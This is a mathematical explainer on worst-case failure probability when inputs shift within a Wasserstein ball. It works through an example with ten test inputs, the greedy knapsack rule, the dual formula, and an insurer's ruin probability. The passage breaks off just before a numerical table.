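# Worst-case failure probability under Wasserstein distribution shift and the distance from inputs to failure

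## Failure regions, distances and transport budgets

Worst-case failure probability under distribution shift measures how likely a system could be to fail when its inputs in use differ somewhat from its test inputs. The idea belongs to distributionally robust optimization, a branch of mathematical optimization that considers the worst distribution in a set of probability distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

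Suppose that an image classifier gets 2% of its test images wrong. That figure holds for images from the same source, in the same proportions, but the error rate can rise if the light changes, somebody replaces the camera, or an opponent edits the pictures. With no limit on the change, the worst-case error rate is 100%, since every future image could be one that the classifier gets wrong. If there is a limit on how far the images may move in total, the worst-case error rate depends on how close the other 98% of the images lie to images that the classifier gets wrong.

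### The failure region and the distance to it

The failure region F is the set of inputs on which the system fails. For an insurer, it might contain every course of events in which the reserves run out. For a classifier, it contains the inputs whose predicted label differs from the true one. The failure rate under a distribution P is P(F), the probability that an input drawn from P lies in F. It is also the average under P of the failure indicator, the function that equals one on F and zero elsewhere. This second description is useful because most of the theory concerns average losses, and the failure indicator is one possible loss.

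The distance to failure of an input x is

d(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ in F,

which is zero if x already fails. The bars stand for some way of measuring the size of a change. For images it is often the Euclidean length of the change, or the largest change to any single pixel. Switching from one to the other alters every d(x), so a budget means little until someone says which measure it uses.

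The worst-case failure probability can depend on whether F includes its boundary. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1, where every point except 0 counts as a failure and all the probability sits at 0. The failure rate is zero, but moving the probability any distance puts all of it in F, so the worst case is 100% for every positive budget. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) requires F to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. The point 0 then counts as a failure, so the failure rate is already 100% at zero budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie between the scores of two labels as an error, which also makes F closed when the scores vary continuously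 with the input.

On a line, d(x) is trivial to compute: if the system fails at a and above, an input x below a has d(x) = a − x. For neural networks it is usually out of reach. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units (units that output the larger of their input and zero), so nobody has a method that is fast on every such network. Two substitutes are available. A search may turn up a failing input at some distance a(x), the attack distance, and then d(x) can be no larger than that. Or a proof may establish that no failing input lies closer than some r(x), the certified radius. Together they give

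r(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ a(x).

A worst case computed from attack distances can therefore only be too low, and one computed from certified radii can only be too high.

### Moving probability mass

The failure rate is measured on the nominal distribution P, which is often a test set of N inputs with weight 1/N each. To describe a shift from P to another distribution Q, Kuhn and colleagues picture the two as piles of sand. A transport plan describes how to turn the first pile into the second by listing how much sand leaves each location and where it goes. Formally, the plan, also called a coupling, is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q.

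Many plans lead from P to the same Q, and some of them are wasteful. The Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest:

W_p(P, Q) = the smallest value, over all plans from P to Q, of (average of ‖x − x′‖^p)^(1/p).

The number p ≥ 1 is called the order. For p = ∞, a maximum replaces the average, and W_∞(P, Q) is the smallest achievable value of the largest single move.

A system takes inputs on a line and fails at 7 and above. Its nominal input distribution P puts probability 1/3 on each of 0, 2 and 6, so the distances to failure are 7, 5 and 1, and the nominal failure rate is zero. A shifted distribution Q puts probability 1/3 on each of 0, 2 and 7. One transport plan from P to Q moves the mass at 6 to 7 and leaves the rest in place, for an average distance of 1/3. Another plan also produces Q by moving the mass at 2 to 7 and the mass at 6 to 2, but its average distance is (5 + 4)/3 = 3. W_1(P,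 Q) is the smallest average distance over all plans, which is 1/3 here. W_2 is the square root of 1/3, about 0.58, and W_∞ is 1.

A plan may also split the mass at a point. Moving half of the mass at 6 to 7 gives an average distance of 1/6 and a failure rate of 1/6. This is allowed even though half an image in a test set can't be moved, because Q is a probability distribution and need not be a test set of the same size. It can give 6 half of its old weight and 7 the other half.

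The transport budget ρ is the largest Wasserstein distance from P that the adversary may use. The worst-case failure probability is then

the highest Q(F) over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

The worst-case failure probability equals the measured failure rate at ρ = 0 and never falls as ρ grows. In the example, with p = 1 and ρ = 1/6, it is 1/6, because no mass lies closer to failure than distance 1. "Adversary" is a figure of speech, since the bound holds for any shift within the budget, whether malicious or accidental.

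Q can be any distribution within the budget, but Blanchet and Murthy show that for a closed failure region F, the adversary only needs to consider leaving the mass at x where it is or moving it to the nearest failing input. It moves the inputs closest to failure first. Stopping short of F uses budget without causing a failure, and going deeper into F uses more budget without raising the failure probability. The worst case therefore depends on the inputs only through their distances d(x) to F. If two systems have the same distribution of d(x) over their test sets, they have the same worst case at every budget, however different they are otherwise.

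The order p determines how heavily long moves count. Kuhn and colleagues prove that W_p never decreases as p rises, so at a fixed ρ a higher order leaves the adversary fewer distributions to choose from.

There is a trap in the notation. Many authors state the budget as a bound δ on the average cost of the plan, where the cost of a move is already the p-th power of its length. The two conventions describe the same set of distributions when

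δ = ρ^p.

Blanchet and Murthy write δ for a bound on the average cost. Sinha and colleagues write ρ for the same kind of bound, but their cost is typically a squared distance, in which case their ρ is the square of the ρ defined above. Le and colleagues write ε for the bound on W_p itself. At p = 1 the average cost and the distance budget are equal. At p = 2 an average cost of 0.01 corresponds to a distance budget of 0.1, so confusing the two misstates the adversary's budget by a factor of ten.

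### Classifiers and the true label

For a classifier the thing that moves is a pair, an image x with its true label y. If the adversary could change y cheaply, the worst case would be silly: take a cat photo that the classifier gets right, leave every pixel alone, declare it a photo of a dog, and count an error. Both Sinha and colleagues and Le and colleagues block this move by making it infinitely expensive. Le and colleagues set the cost of going from (x, y) to (x′, y′) to

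‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

Any transport plan with finite cost now preserves labels, so a cat photo's distance to failure is its distance to the nearest image that the classifier does not classify as a cat.

This choice has two consequences. First, the share of each class stays fixed. If cats make up 10% of the test set and 30% of the images in use, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is infinite, so no finite ρ covers the shift, even though such a shift may be ordinary. Second, an image keeps its label however far it moves. This is clearly right for changes too small to notice, but a large enough change may really turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the formula would still count the answer "dog" as an error. The worst case is therefore most believable when the moves are short.

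The same device can impose other limits on the adversary. Sinha and colleagues note that assigning an infinite transport cost to changes outside a small region of an image confines the adversary to that region.

### Where the radius comes from

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Researchers use these balls for two different purposes, and a radius that suits one may be meaningless for the other.

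One purpose is to cover sampling error. A test set is a finite sample from some unknown distribution, and the ball around the sample should be large enough to contain that distribution. For order 1, and for distributions whose tails decay exponentially, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius that achieves this with probability at least 1 − β. Once N is large enough it is

ρ_N = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max{m, 2}),

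where m is the number of coordinates of an input (the case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula) and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the tails. The radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but in high dimensions it does so terribly slowly. Halving it takes 2^m times as much data when m is above 2. With ten coordinates that is 1,024 times as much, and a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates.

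Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the formula too conservative for practice and advise setting the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which resample the data or hold part of them back. However, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out, a heuristic radius no longer guarantees that the ball contains the true distribution. If the system is fixed and sampling error is the only concern, the ball is unnecessary and an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion is enough. The width of that interval does not depend on m. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's problem is harder because they use the same data to choose a decision and to evaluate it.

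The other purpose is to cover a shift after deployment, when the inputs come from a different distribution. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) describes an operator who stores energy in electric vehicles and has records of the losses that departing vehicles caused. Later departures may follow another distribution. Provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without assuming some connection between the two distributions, and a bound on the Wasserstein distance between them supplies one. Someone has to choose this bound by assumption, because even perfect knowledge of the old distribution would not show how far the new one will drift.

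Sometimes data can guide the choice of ρ. Blanchet and Murthy observe that any coupling gives an upper bound on the transport cost, because the transport cost is the minimum over all couplings. For example, if engineers photograph the same scenes with the old camera and the new one, the average distance between paired images is an upper bound on W_1 between the two sets of photographs. When there are no data from the new conditions, it is sensible to report the worst case for a range of ρ.

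*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) usefully separates the two purposes. Its ball is centered on the unknown training distribution and covers only the shift, while a separate step handles the finite sample. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses a single ball around the sample to cover both, which works whenever the test distribution lies inside it. By the triangle inequality, a radius of ρ₁ + ρ₂ is enough if the sample lies within ρ₁ of the training distribution and the shift is at most ρ₂. For images, ρ₁ shrinks so slowly as the sample grows that the sum may be too large to be informative. The alternative is to treat the test set as the nominal distribution and let ρ stand for shift alone, in which case the result inherits any sampling error in the test set.

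### Why not a likelihood-ratio ball?

An older way to define a ball around P compares probabilities and ignores distances. The best-known version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities under Q and under P. This kind of ball lets the adversary reweight inputs that already have probability, so that two failures in a hundred count as four, but not create new inputs. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proves that if the divergence of Q from a sample is finite, all of Q's probability lies on the sampled points. In the example with inputs at 0, 2 and 6, the worst-case failure probability is therefore zero for a Kullback-Leibler ball of any size, even though one input is at distance 1 from failure. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add that if the true distribution is continuous, no such ball around a sample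 contains it. By contrast, *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any chosen outcome (this needs a finite order and finite costs, since at p = ∞ nothing moves further than ρ). Reweighting is still the natural model when the users stay the same and only their proportions change. Some other ratio-based balls do allow new inputs, and Kuhn and colleagues show that those based on the reversed Kullback-Leibler divergence and the total variation distance are among them. Total variation, though, amounts to a transport cost of 1 for every move, regardless of length. With a budget of ρ in that distance, the worst-case failure probability is the nominal rate plus ρ, up to a maximum of 1, however far the inputs are from the failure region.

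## Ten test inputs with known distances: spending the budget greedily

The worst case is easiest to compute for a finite test set with a known distance to failure for every input. Take an invented system with ten equally likely test inputs, at distances

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0

from the failure region. The first input already fails, so the nominal failure rate is 10%. Let p = 1 and ρ = 0.05.

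At order 1, the budget limits the average distance moved. Each input carries a tenth of the probability, so moving all of its mass over a distance d adds d/10 to the average. Multiplying by ten gives the adversary a total distance of 0.5, and moving a whole input into the failure region uses up that input's distance. The second input uses 0.1 and the third uses 0.2, which leaves 0.2. The fourth needs 0.3, so the adversary can move only two thirds of its mass. Counting the first input, which already failed, 1 + 2 + 2/3 inputs out of ten now fail, which raises the failure rate from 10% to about 36.7%.

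The budget of 0.05 limits only the average distance moved, so some of the mass can move 0.3 while most of it stays where it is. If every working input moved 0.05 straight towards the failure region, the shift would use nearly the whole budget and the failure rate would stay at 10%, because the nearest working input is 0.1 away. An accidental shift will rarely raise the failure rate as much as the worst one, and the 36.7% doesn't measure how likely any particular shift is.

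### The rule for any finite test set

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2024), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, state the general result for p = 1 and a closed failure region. Number the N test inputs so that d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N, and let j be the largest number for which

d₁ + … + d_j ≤ Nρ.

If j = N, the adversary can afford every input and the worst-case failure probability is 1. Otherwise it is

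(j + k)/N, where k = (Nρ − (d₁ + … + d_j)) / d_{j+1}.

In the example, Nρ = 0.5, j = 3 and k = (0.5 − 0.3)/0.3 = 2/3. Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz (2026), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, restate the theorem and credit its proof to earlier papers by Blanchet and Murthy and by Gao and Kleywegt (2016), *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

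The theorem also supplies a distribution that attains the worst case. For the ten inputs it has

- probability 0.1 on the first input, which fails without moving,
- probability 0.1 on the failing input nearest to the second, and 0.1 on the one nearest to the third,
- probability 0.067 on the failing input nearest to the fourth, and 0.033 on the fourth input itself,
- probability 0.1 on each of the other six inputs, which stay put and still work.

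Gao and Kleywegt show that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points, because at most one input has to split.

The adversary runs out of budget at distance 0.3, so 0.3 is the distance cutoff for ρ = 0.05. The worst case would still be 36.7% if the last six inputs were at any other distances of 0.3 or more. Computing it therefore requires accurate distances only for the few nearest inputs. For the rest, it is enough to know that they are no closer than the cutoff.

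The inputs can be complicated objects, as long as their distances to failure can be computed. Bomze and colleagues use a symmetric matrix Q as the input. In a portfolio problem, Q could hold the covariances of asset returns, and xᵀQx would then be the variance of a portfolio that puts a share x_i of the money into asset i. The system fails when xᵀQx exceeds a threshold t. Suppose we measure a change to Q by the largest change to any one entry. Since the shares are non-negative and add up to one, adding c to every entry raises xᵀQx by exactly c, and no other change of that size raises it by more. A safe matrix is therefore at distance t − xᵀQx from failure, and the worst-case distribution moves it by adding that amount to every entry. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ten numbers on a line.

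### Why the nearest inputs go first

The first step is to reduce the search over all distributions in the Wasserstein ball to a choice of N numbers. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) gives a short proof of this reduction for operations that overrun their allotted time, and the argument works for any failure region.

Take any transport plan within the budget, and let z_i be the share of input i's mass that ends up in the failure region. All of that mass travels at least d_i. The average distance moved is therefore at least (z₁d₁ + … + z_N d_N)/N, and since it is at most ρ,

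z₁d₁ + … + z_N d_N ≤ Nρ.

Conversely, if shares z_i between 0 and 1 satisfy this inequality, a plan within the budget achieves them by moving the share z_i of each input i to its nearest failing input and leaving the rest in place. The worst-case failure probability is therefore the largest value of (z₁ + … + z_N)/N under this inequality.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a knapsack of limited capacity from several materials, each with a value and a weight, and may take any fraction of each. Here the capacity is Nρ, and each whole input has value 1 and weight d_i. To maximize the total value, one takes the materials with the highest value per unit of weight first. That ratio is 1/d_i, so the nearest inputs go first.

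An exchange argument proves that this order is optimal. If a plan moves some of input j while part of a nearer input i is still in place, we can put back some of j's mass and move the same amount of i's mass instead, until either i has moved entirely or j is back in place. The failure probability doesn't change, but the plan uses less of the budget, since i is nearer. After finitely many exchanges no such pair remains, so the plan moves the inputs in order of distance, with the same failure probability as before and no more of the budget used. Among plans that follow this order, the greedy plan has the highest failure probability because it continues until the budget runs out, so no plan within the budget can do better.

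An adversary could use the budget of 0.5 to move the inputs at distances 0.1 and 0.4 to failure, for a failure rate of 30%. Moving the input at 0.2 instead of the one at 0.4 gives the same rate and leaves 0.2 of the budget. That is enough to move two thirds of the probability mass of the input at 0.3, which raises the rate to 36.7%.

The proof assumes that a nearest failing input exists. The surgery problem has none, because an operation overruns only if it lasts strictly longer than its slot. Stretching a recorded duration to exactly the length of the slot therefore causes no failure, but stretching it slightly further does, so the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the greedy value. Gao and Kleywegt prove more generally that, at any positive budget, including or excluding the boundary of the failure region does not change the worst-case value.

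Caserta and colleagues note that once the durations are sorted, the greedy calculation needs only a single pass through them. Finding the distances is the hard part, and the greedy calculation takes almost no time even with a million test inputs.

### What it means to split an input

Two thirds of the fourth input fails in the worst case, and for a deployed system that fraction is a frequency. Suppose the system classifies road signs and the fourth test input is a sign photographed at dusk, which represents a tenth of all the scenes the system will encounter. In the worst-case distribution, two thirds of those dusk scenes have changed by 0.3, say because the light is poorer, and the system misclassifies them. The remaining third look the same as they did in the test.

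Gao and Kleywegt make this precise by replacing each test input with K identical copies and letting the adversary move only whole copies. For the ten inputs, K = 1 gives a worst case of 30%, because the adversary can make two further inputs fail, but moving the nearest three would use 0.6, which is over the budget. With K = 2 there are twenty copies and twice the total budget, and the adversary can make seven copies fail, or 35%. With K = 3 it can make eleven of the thirty copies fail, which matches the 36.7% worst case when an input can be split. When K copies can't reproduce the split exactly, the result falls short of that worst case by less than 1/(NK).

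A ban on splitting would therefore change little for a large test set. With 10,000 equally weighted images, the difference is below 0.01 percentage points. But if the inputs had unequal weights, the ban would leave the adversary with the ordinary knapsack problem, in which every item is all or nothing, and that problem is NP-hard. Allowing fractions makes the answer simpler to compute and, for a distribution over future inputs, more accurate.

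### How the worst case grows with the budget

The table gives the budgets at which the adversary finishes moving one of the ten inputs. Between consecutive rows, the failure rate rises linearly with the budget.

| Budget ρ | Worst-case failure rate | Distance of the next input | Rise per further 0.01 of budget, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.2 | 5 |
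| 0.03 | 30% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.06 | 40% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.16 | 60% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.24 | 70% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.34 | 80% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.49 | 90% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.69 | 100% | none left | 0 |

The curve is steepest at the start and flattens as the adversary runs out of inputs close to failure. The first 0.01 of budget adds as many failures as the last 0.20. The slope is 1/d, where d is the distance of the input the adversary is moving. This slope is also the multiplier λ in the dual formula for the insurer's ruin probability.

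The failure rate reaches 100% at ρ = 0.69, the average of the ten distances. The same holds for every finite test set at p = 1, because moving every input to failure requires a budget equal to the average distance. When p > 1, long moves count more heavily, and the ρ needed for a 100% failure rate on these ten inputs is larger.

### The slope at small budgets

For very small budgets there is a simpler formula. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, consider a nominal distribution on finitely many inputs and let η be the smallest nonzero distance to failure. They prove that the worst-case failure probability is

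nominal failure rate + ρ/η

as long as ρ is no larger than the smallest value of (weight × distance) among the inputs that don't fail. Up to that point the adversary is still paying for the nearest working input. In the example η = 0.1 and the weight is 0.1, so the formula holds up to ρ = 0.01, where it gives 10% + 0.01/0.1 = 20%, in agreement with the table.

The range in which the formula is exact shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 equally weighted inputs and the same η, the formula is guaranteed to be exact only up to ρ = 0.00001, where the failure rate has risen by 0.01 percentage points. The slope also depends only on the test input closest to failure. Ho-Nguyen and Wright restrict the result to finitely many inputs because most continuous distributions have inputs arbitrarily close to failure, which makes the margin zero.

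The formula is more useful as an upper bound, since it can never be too low. Any mass that newly fails has travelled at least η, so a budget of ρ can add at most ρ/η to the failure rate, however large ρ is. At ρ = 0.05 this gives 60%, which is correct but far above the true 36.7%. A small change makes it less sensitive to the nearest input. Choose any distance η > 0, concede that every input closer than η might fail, and apply the same reasoning to the others:

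worst-case failure probability ≤ (share of inputs closer than η) + ρ/η.

With η = 0.2 the bound is 20% + 25% = 45%. This still overshoots, but you can get it by showing that at most 20% of inputs lie within 0.2 of failure, without knowing any individual distance.

The surgery example uses the same ratio. If the slot is longer than any recorded duration of that operation, the nominal overrun rate is zero, and Caserta and colleagues bound the worst case by ρ divided by the gap between the slot and the longest record. If the longest record is 90 minutes, the slot is 120 minutes and durations may shift by 1.5 minutes on average, the worst-case overrun probability is at most 1.5/30 = 5%. The bound is exact for a hospital with twenty records, one of them at 90 minutes, because moving that record to 120 minutes uses the whole budget. With more records, most of them well below 90 minutes, the true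 worst case is lower.

The ratio also appears in control engineering. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) estimates regions that should contain the future states of a dynamical system. Its guarantee under a shift of order 1 has an added term that depends on the Wasserstein radius divided by the radius of the adversarial changes the regions are built to tolerate.

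### Equal failure rates, different worst cases

Since the worst case depends on the distances, two systems with the same measured failure rate can respond to a shift very differently. Even the failure rate and the average distance to failure together don't determine the worst case. The example below compares the system above, called A, with two others that, like A, have ten equally likely inputs, one of which fails.

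- In system B the other nine inputs all lie at distance 0.767.
- In system C four inputs lie at distance 0.05 and five at distance 1.34.

All three have a nominal failure rate of 10% and an average distance of 0.69.

| Budget ρ | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 11.3% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 36.7% | 16.5% | 52.2% |
| 0.30 | 76% | 49.1% | 70.9% |
| 0.69 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

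At ρ = 0.05, system C's worst-case failure probability is more than three times system B's. The two would look equal in a test that counted errors, even if it also reported the average distance. The ranking can also depend on the budget. C is worse than A at ρ = 0.05 but better at ρ = 0.30, because C has more inputs very close to failure and A has more at moderate distances.

System B has the lowest possible worst case for its average distance. The curve of the worst case against ρ starts at the nominal rate, reaches 100% when ρ equals the average distance, and never bends upwards, so it can't fall below the straight line between those two points, which is system B's curve. The average distance therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, but it gives no useful upper bound. For example, moving the five far inputs of system C from 1.34 to 10 would raise its average distance more than sevenfold,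 to 5.02, but the worst case at ρ = 0.05 would only drop from 52.2% to 50.3%.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright mention another objection to the average distance as a goal for training classifiers. They cite a result of Fawzi and colleagues that a lower error rate goes with a lower average distance, so improving one worsens the other. They say researchers seldom use the average distance as a training goal for this reason.

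What does determine the answer is the average over the nearest inputs only. Pick a failure rate q between 0 and 1, and take the share q of inputs closest to failure, counting those that already fail as distance zero. Generalizing an earlier result by Xie, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case failure probability is at most q exactly when

q × (average distance of that nearest share) ≥ ρ.

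The left side is the budget needed to make the share q of inputs nearest to failure fail. For system A and q = 40%, the four nearest inputs have an average distance of 0.15, so the left side is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. This exceeds the budget of 0.05, so the worst case is below 40%. For system C and q = 50%, the five nearest inputs have an average distance of only 0.04, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, and the adversary can make all five fail with budget left over. Financial analysts call an average over the worst share of outcomes the conditional value-at-risk. A designer who wants to keep the worst case low can use the inequality as a constraint when choosing a plan or a classifier.

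## An insurer's ruin probability: enlarging the failure region

Blanchet and Murthy work through a case with infinitely many possible inputs, each of which is the whole path of an insurer's reserve over time. The insurer estimates its chance of bankruptcy from a convenient but imperfect model of the reserve, and wants to know how high that chance could be if the model is somewhat wrong. As with the ten test inputs, the worst-case adversary moves the inputs nearest to failure first. But there is no finite list to sort, so the worst-case probability is found by minimizing over a single number.

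### The reserve and its Brownian approximation

The example starts from the Cramér–Lundberg model, a standard model in insurance mathematics. An insurer has starting capital u. Claims arrive at random, ν per unit of time on average, and their sizes X₁, X₂, … are independent with mean m₁ and mean square m₂. Premiums come in steadily and exceed the average cost of claims by a fraction η, the safety loading. If N(t) claims have arrived by time t, the reserve is

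R(t) = u + (1 + η)νm₁t − (X₁ + … + X_N(t)).

Ruin means that the reserve reaches zero at some point up to time T. There is no simple way to compute its probability, and for an unusual contract, such as one that covers extreme climate events, the insurer may have too few past claims to know how their sizes are distributed. A common shortcut replaces the random part of the claims with a Brownian motion B(t), a continuous random path whose changes follow a normal distribution:

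R_B(t) = u + ηνm₁t − √(νm₂) B(t).

This needs only m₁ and m₂, and its ruin probability has a closed formula. With μ = ηνm₁, σ² = νm₂ and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, it is

ψ_B(u) = Φ(−(u + μT)/(σ√T)) + e^(−2μu/σ²) Φ(−(u − μT)/(σ√T)).

The weakness of the shortcut is that a real reserve drops suddenly when a large claim arrives, whereas a Brownian path never jumps.

The nominal distribution P is therefore the distribution of the paths R_B, and the failure region F contains every path that reaches zero by time T. The distance between two paths is the J₁ metric, which is roughly the largest gap between the two reserves at any moment. The metric also allows small shifts in timing and adds the size of the shift to the distance, so two paths stay close if the same claim arrives slightly earlier in one of them. A Kullback-Leibler ball around P would be useless because Brownian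 paths jump with probability zero, so the ball would exclude the Cramér–Lundberg process, which has jumps, however large its radius.

### Putting a price on distance

For any nominal distribution and any closed failure region, Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst-case failure probability equals

the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of λρ^p + E[(1 − λd(X)^p)⁺].

Here E is the average over inputs X from the nominal distribution, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This is the dual formula. (In their notation the failure region is A, and c(x, A) = d(x)^p is the cheapest cost of moving x into A.)

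To interpret λ, suppose the adversary has no budget limit but loses λ for each unit of transport cost and gains 1 for each unit of probability mass that ends up in the failure region. Moving a unit of mass from x to the nearest failing input then yields a net gain of 1 − λd(x)^p. If that is negative, the adversary leaves the mass where it is and gains nothing. The second term of the formula is the adversary's total net gain, and the first term is the value of the budget at a rate of λ per unit.

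One half of the proof is short. Take any λ ≥ 0 and any transport plan within the budget, and let the pair (X, X′) follow that plan, so that X has the nominal distribution and X′ the shifted one. Write 1_F for the failure indicator. Then

1_F(X′) − λ‖X − X′‖^p ≤ (1 − λd(X)^p)⁺.

If X′ fails, the move was at least d(X) long, so the left side is at most 1 − λd(X)^p. If X′ does not fail, the left side is at most zero, and the right side is never negative. Averaging over the plan gives

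Q(F) ≤ λ · (average of ‖X − X′‖^p) + E[(1 − λd(X)^p)⁺] ≤ λρ^p + E[(1 − λd(X)^p)⁺].

This holds for every plan within the budget and every λ, so no choice of λ can give a value below the worst case.

For the other half, we need a λ and a plan for which both inequalities are equalities. Let the adversary move all mass within distance t of the failure region F into F, and raise t from zero until the average p-th power of the distance moved reaches the budget ρ^p. That t is the distance cutoff. If some mass lies at exactly t, the adversary moves only as much of it as the budget allows. Set λ* = 1/t^p. All the mass that moves has d(x) ≤ t, so its profit 1 − λ*d(x)^p is not negative, and the mass that stays outside F has d(x) ≥ t, so its profit is not positive. The first inequality is therefore an equality, and so is the second, because the plan uses the whole budget. If the budget is large enough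 to move everything, λ = 0 gives the correct answer of 1.

As with the greedy rule, if some inputs have no nearest failing input, plans can approach the worst case, but there may be none that attains it. Gao and Kleywegt also prove the formula by constructing plans, which they find by setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero. Here that derivative is the budget ρ^p minus the average transport cost of moving into the failure region every input whose distance from it is below the cutoff. Blanchet and Murthy's proof is longer because their theorem covers general losses as well as failure indicators, and inputs as complicated as random paths. They first prove it for compact spaces using a standard duality theorem from convex analysis, then extend it to larger spaces by filling them with a growing sequence of compact subsets.

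The ten test inputs give a quick check. There p = 1, ρ = 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.3, so λ* = 1/0.3. The first term is 0.05/0.3 = 0.167. In the second term, the inputs at distances 0, 0.1 and 0.2 contribute 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and all the others contribute zero, for an average of 2/10 = 0.2. The total is 0.367, the same 36.7% as before. A worse guess at the cutoff gives a higher number: 40% for a cutoff of 0.2, and 37.5% for a cutoff of 0.4. This makes the formula forgiving in practice, since a badly chosen λ makes the bound looser but never invalid. (For p = 1, (1 − λd(x))⁺ is also the lowest function with Lipschitz constant λ that lies above the failure indicator, which links the formula to Lipschitz bounds for classifiers.)

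The dual formula averages over the nominal distribution alone, so evaluating it doesn't require searching through or sampling from the other distributions in the ball. The insurer can therefore do every calculation within the Brownian model, even though the purpose is to guard against that model being wrong.

### The enlarged failure region

The plan that attains the worst case moves every input within the cutoff into the failure region. The worst-case failure probability is therefore the nominal probability of a larger region, which contains every input at distance t or less from failure:

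worst-case failure probability = P(d(X) ≤ t), where t = (1/λ*)^(1/p).

An analyst can enlarge the failure region instead of changing the distribution. The enlargement t is usually much larger than the budget ρ. In the ten-input example, t is 0.3 and ρ is 0.05.

The theorem has a continuity condition. Let h(s) be the average cost of moving all inputs whose cost is at most s. If h is continuous in s, which rules out any positive probability at one exact nonzero distance, then the theorem holds as stated. The ten test inputs violate the condition. A tenth of the probability lies at exactly 0.3, so the enlarged region has nominal probability 40%, which is more than the adversary can achieve. The correct value counts only part of the mass at the cutoff:

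P(d(X) < t) + k · P(d(X) = t), where k = (ρ^p − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁).

C₁ is the average cost of moving all mass at distance less than t, and C₂ also includes the mass at distance exactly t. For the ten inputs, C₁ = 0.03 and C₂ = 0.06, which gives k = 2/3, the same value as the greedy rule. The first version of the paper stated the theorem without the condition, and Blanchet and Murthy credit a comment by Rui Gao for prompting them to add a remark about it. For a large test set the difference is tiny, unless many inputs share the same distance.

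### Ruin with less starting capital

To apply the theorem to the insurer we need the distance from a path to ruin. Suppose that the lowest reserve along a path, up to time T, is m. Lowering the whole path by m makes it touch zero. No smaller change does, since the altered path must be at zero at some moment, and the original is never below m. Shifting the timing only adds to the distance. So d(x) is simply the lowest point of the path. (This holds when the distance is in units of the reserve. Blanchet and Murthy define it between the underlying Brownian paths, which differ from the reserve by a factor of √(νm₂).)

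Lowering the whole path also lowers the starting capital, which the insurer knows. But requiring every path to start at u would make no difference, because a sudden loss of m immediately after the start leads to ruin at the same distance.

The enlarged failure region consists of the paths that fall to t or below. If we slide such a path down by t, it starts at u − t and reaches zero. The worst-case ruin probability is therefore the ordinary Brownian ruin probability for an insurer with less capital:

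ψ_rob(u) = ψ_B(ũ), where ũ = u − t.

The continuity condition holds because the lowest point of a Brownian path has a continuous distribution. The only remaining unknown is t, which Blanchet and Murthy find by simulating Brownian paths and solving for λ* on the simulated sample.

They also consider an insurer with two lines of business and reserves R₁ and R₂. Its regulator lets it transfer only a fraction β of one line's reserve to the other, so ruin occurs when βR₁ + R₂ or R₁ + βR₂ falls to zero. The enlargement raises both thresholds from zero to t√(1 + β²), which shifts each boundary line outwards by t. If the managers trust the model of one line less than the other, they can give changes in that line's reserve less weight in the distance, and the region then grows further in that direction.

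### How much capital the worst case requires

The numerical example uses T = 100, an average of one claim per unit of time, a safety loading of 0.1 and order p = 2. Claim sizes follow a Pareto distribution in which a claim exceeds x with probability x^(−2.2) for x ≥ 1, so m₁ is about 1.83 and m₂ is 11. The insurer does not know this distribution and estimates m₁ and m₂ from a sample of claims.

For comparison, Blanchet and Murthy use a large-deviation approximation, a formula for the true ruin probability that becomes exact as u grows. They report ratios to this approximation, and the fifth column of the table follows from those ratios.

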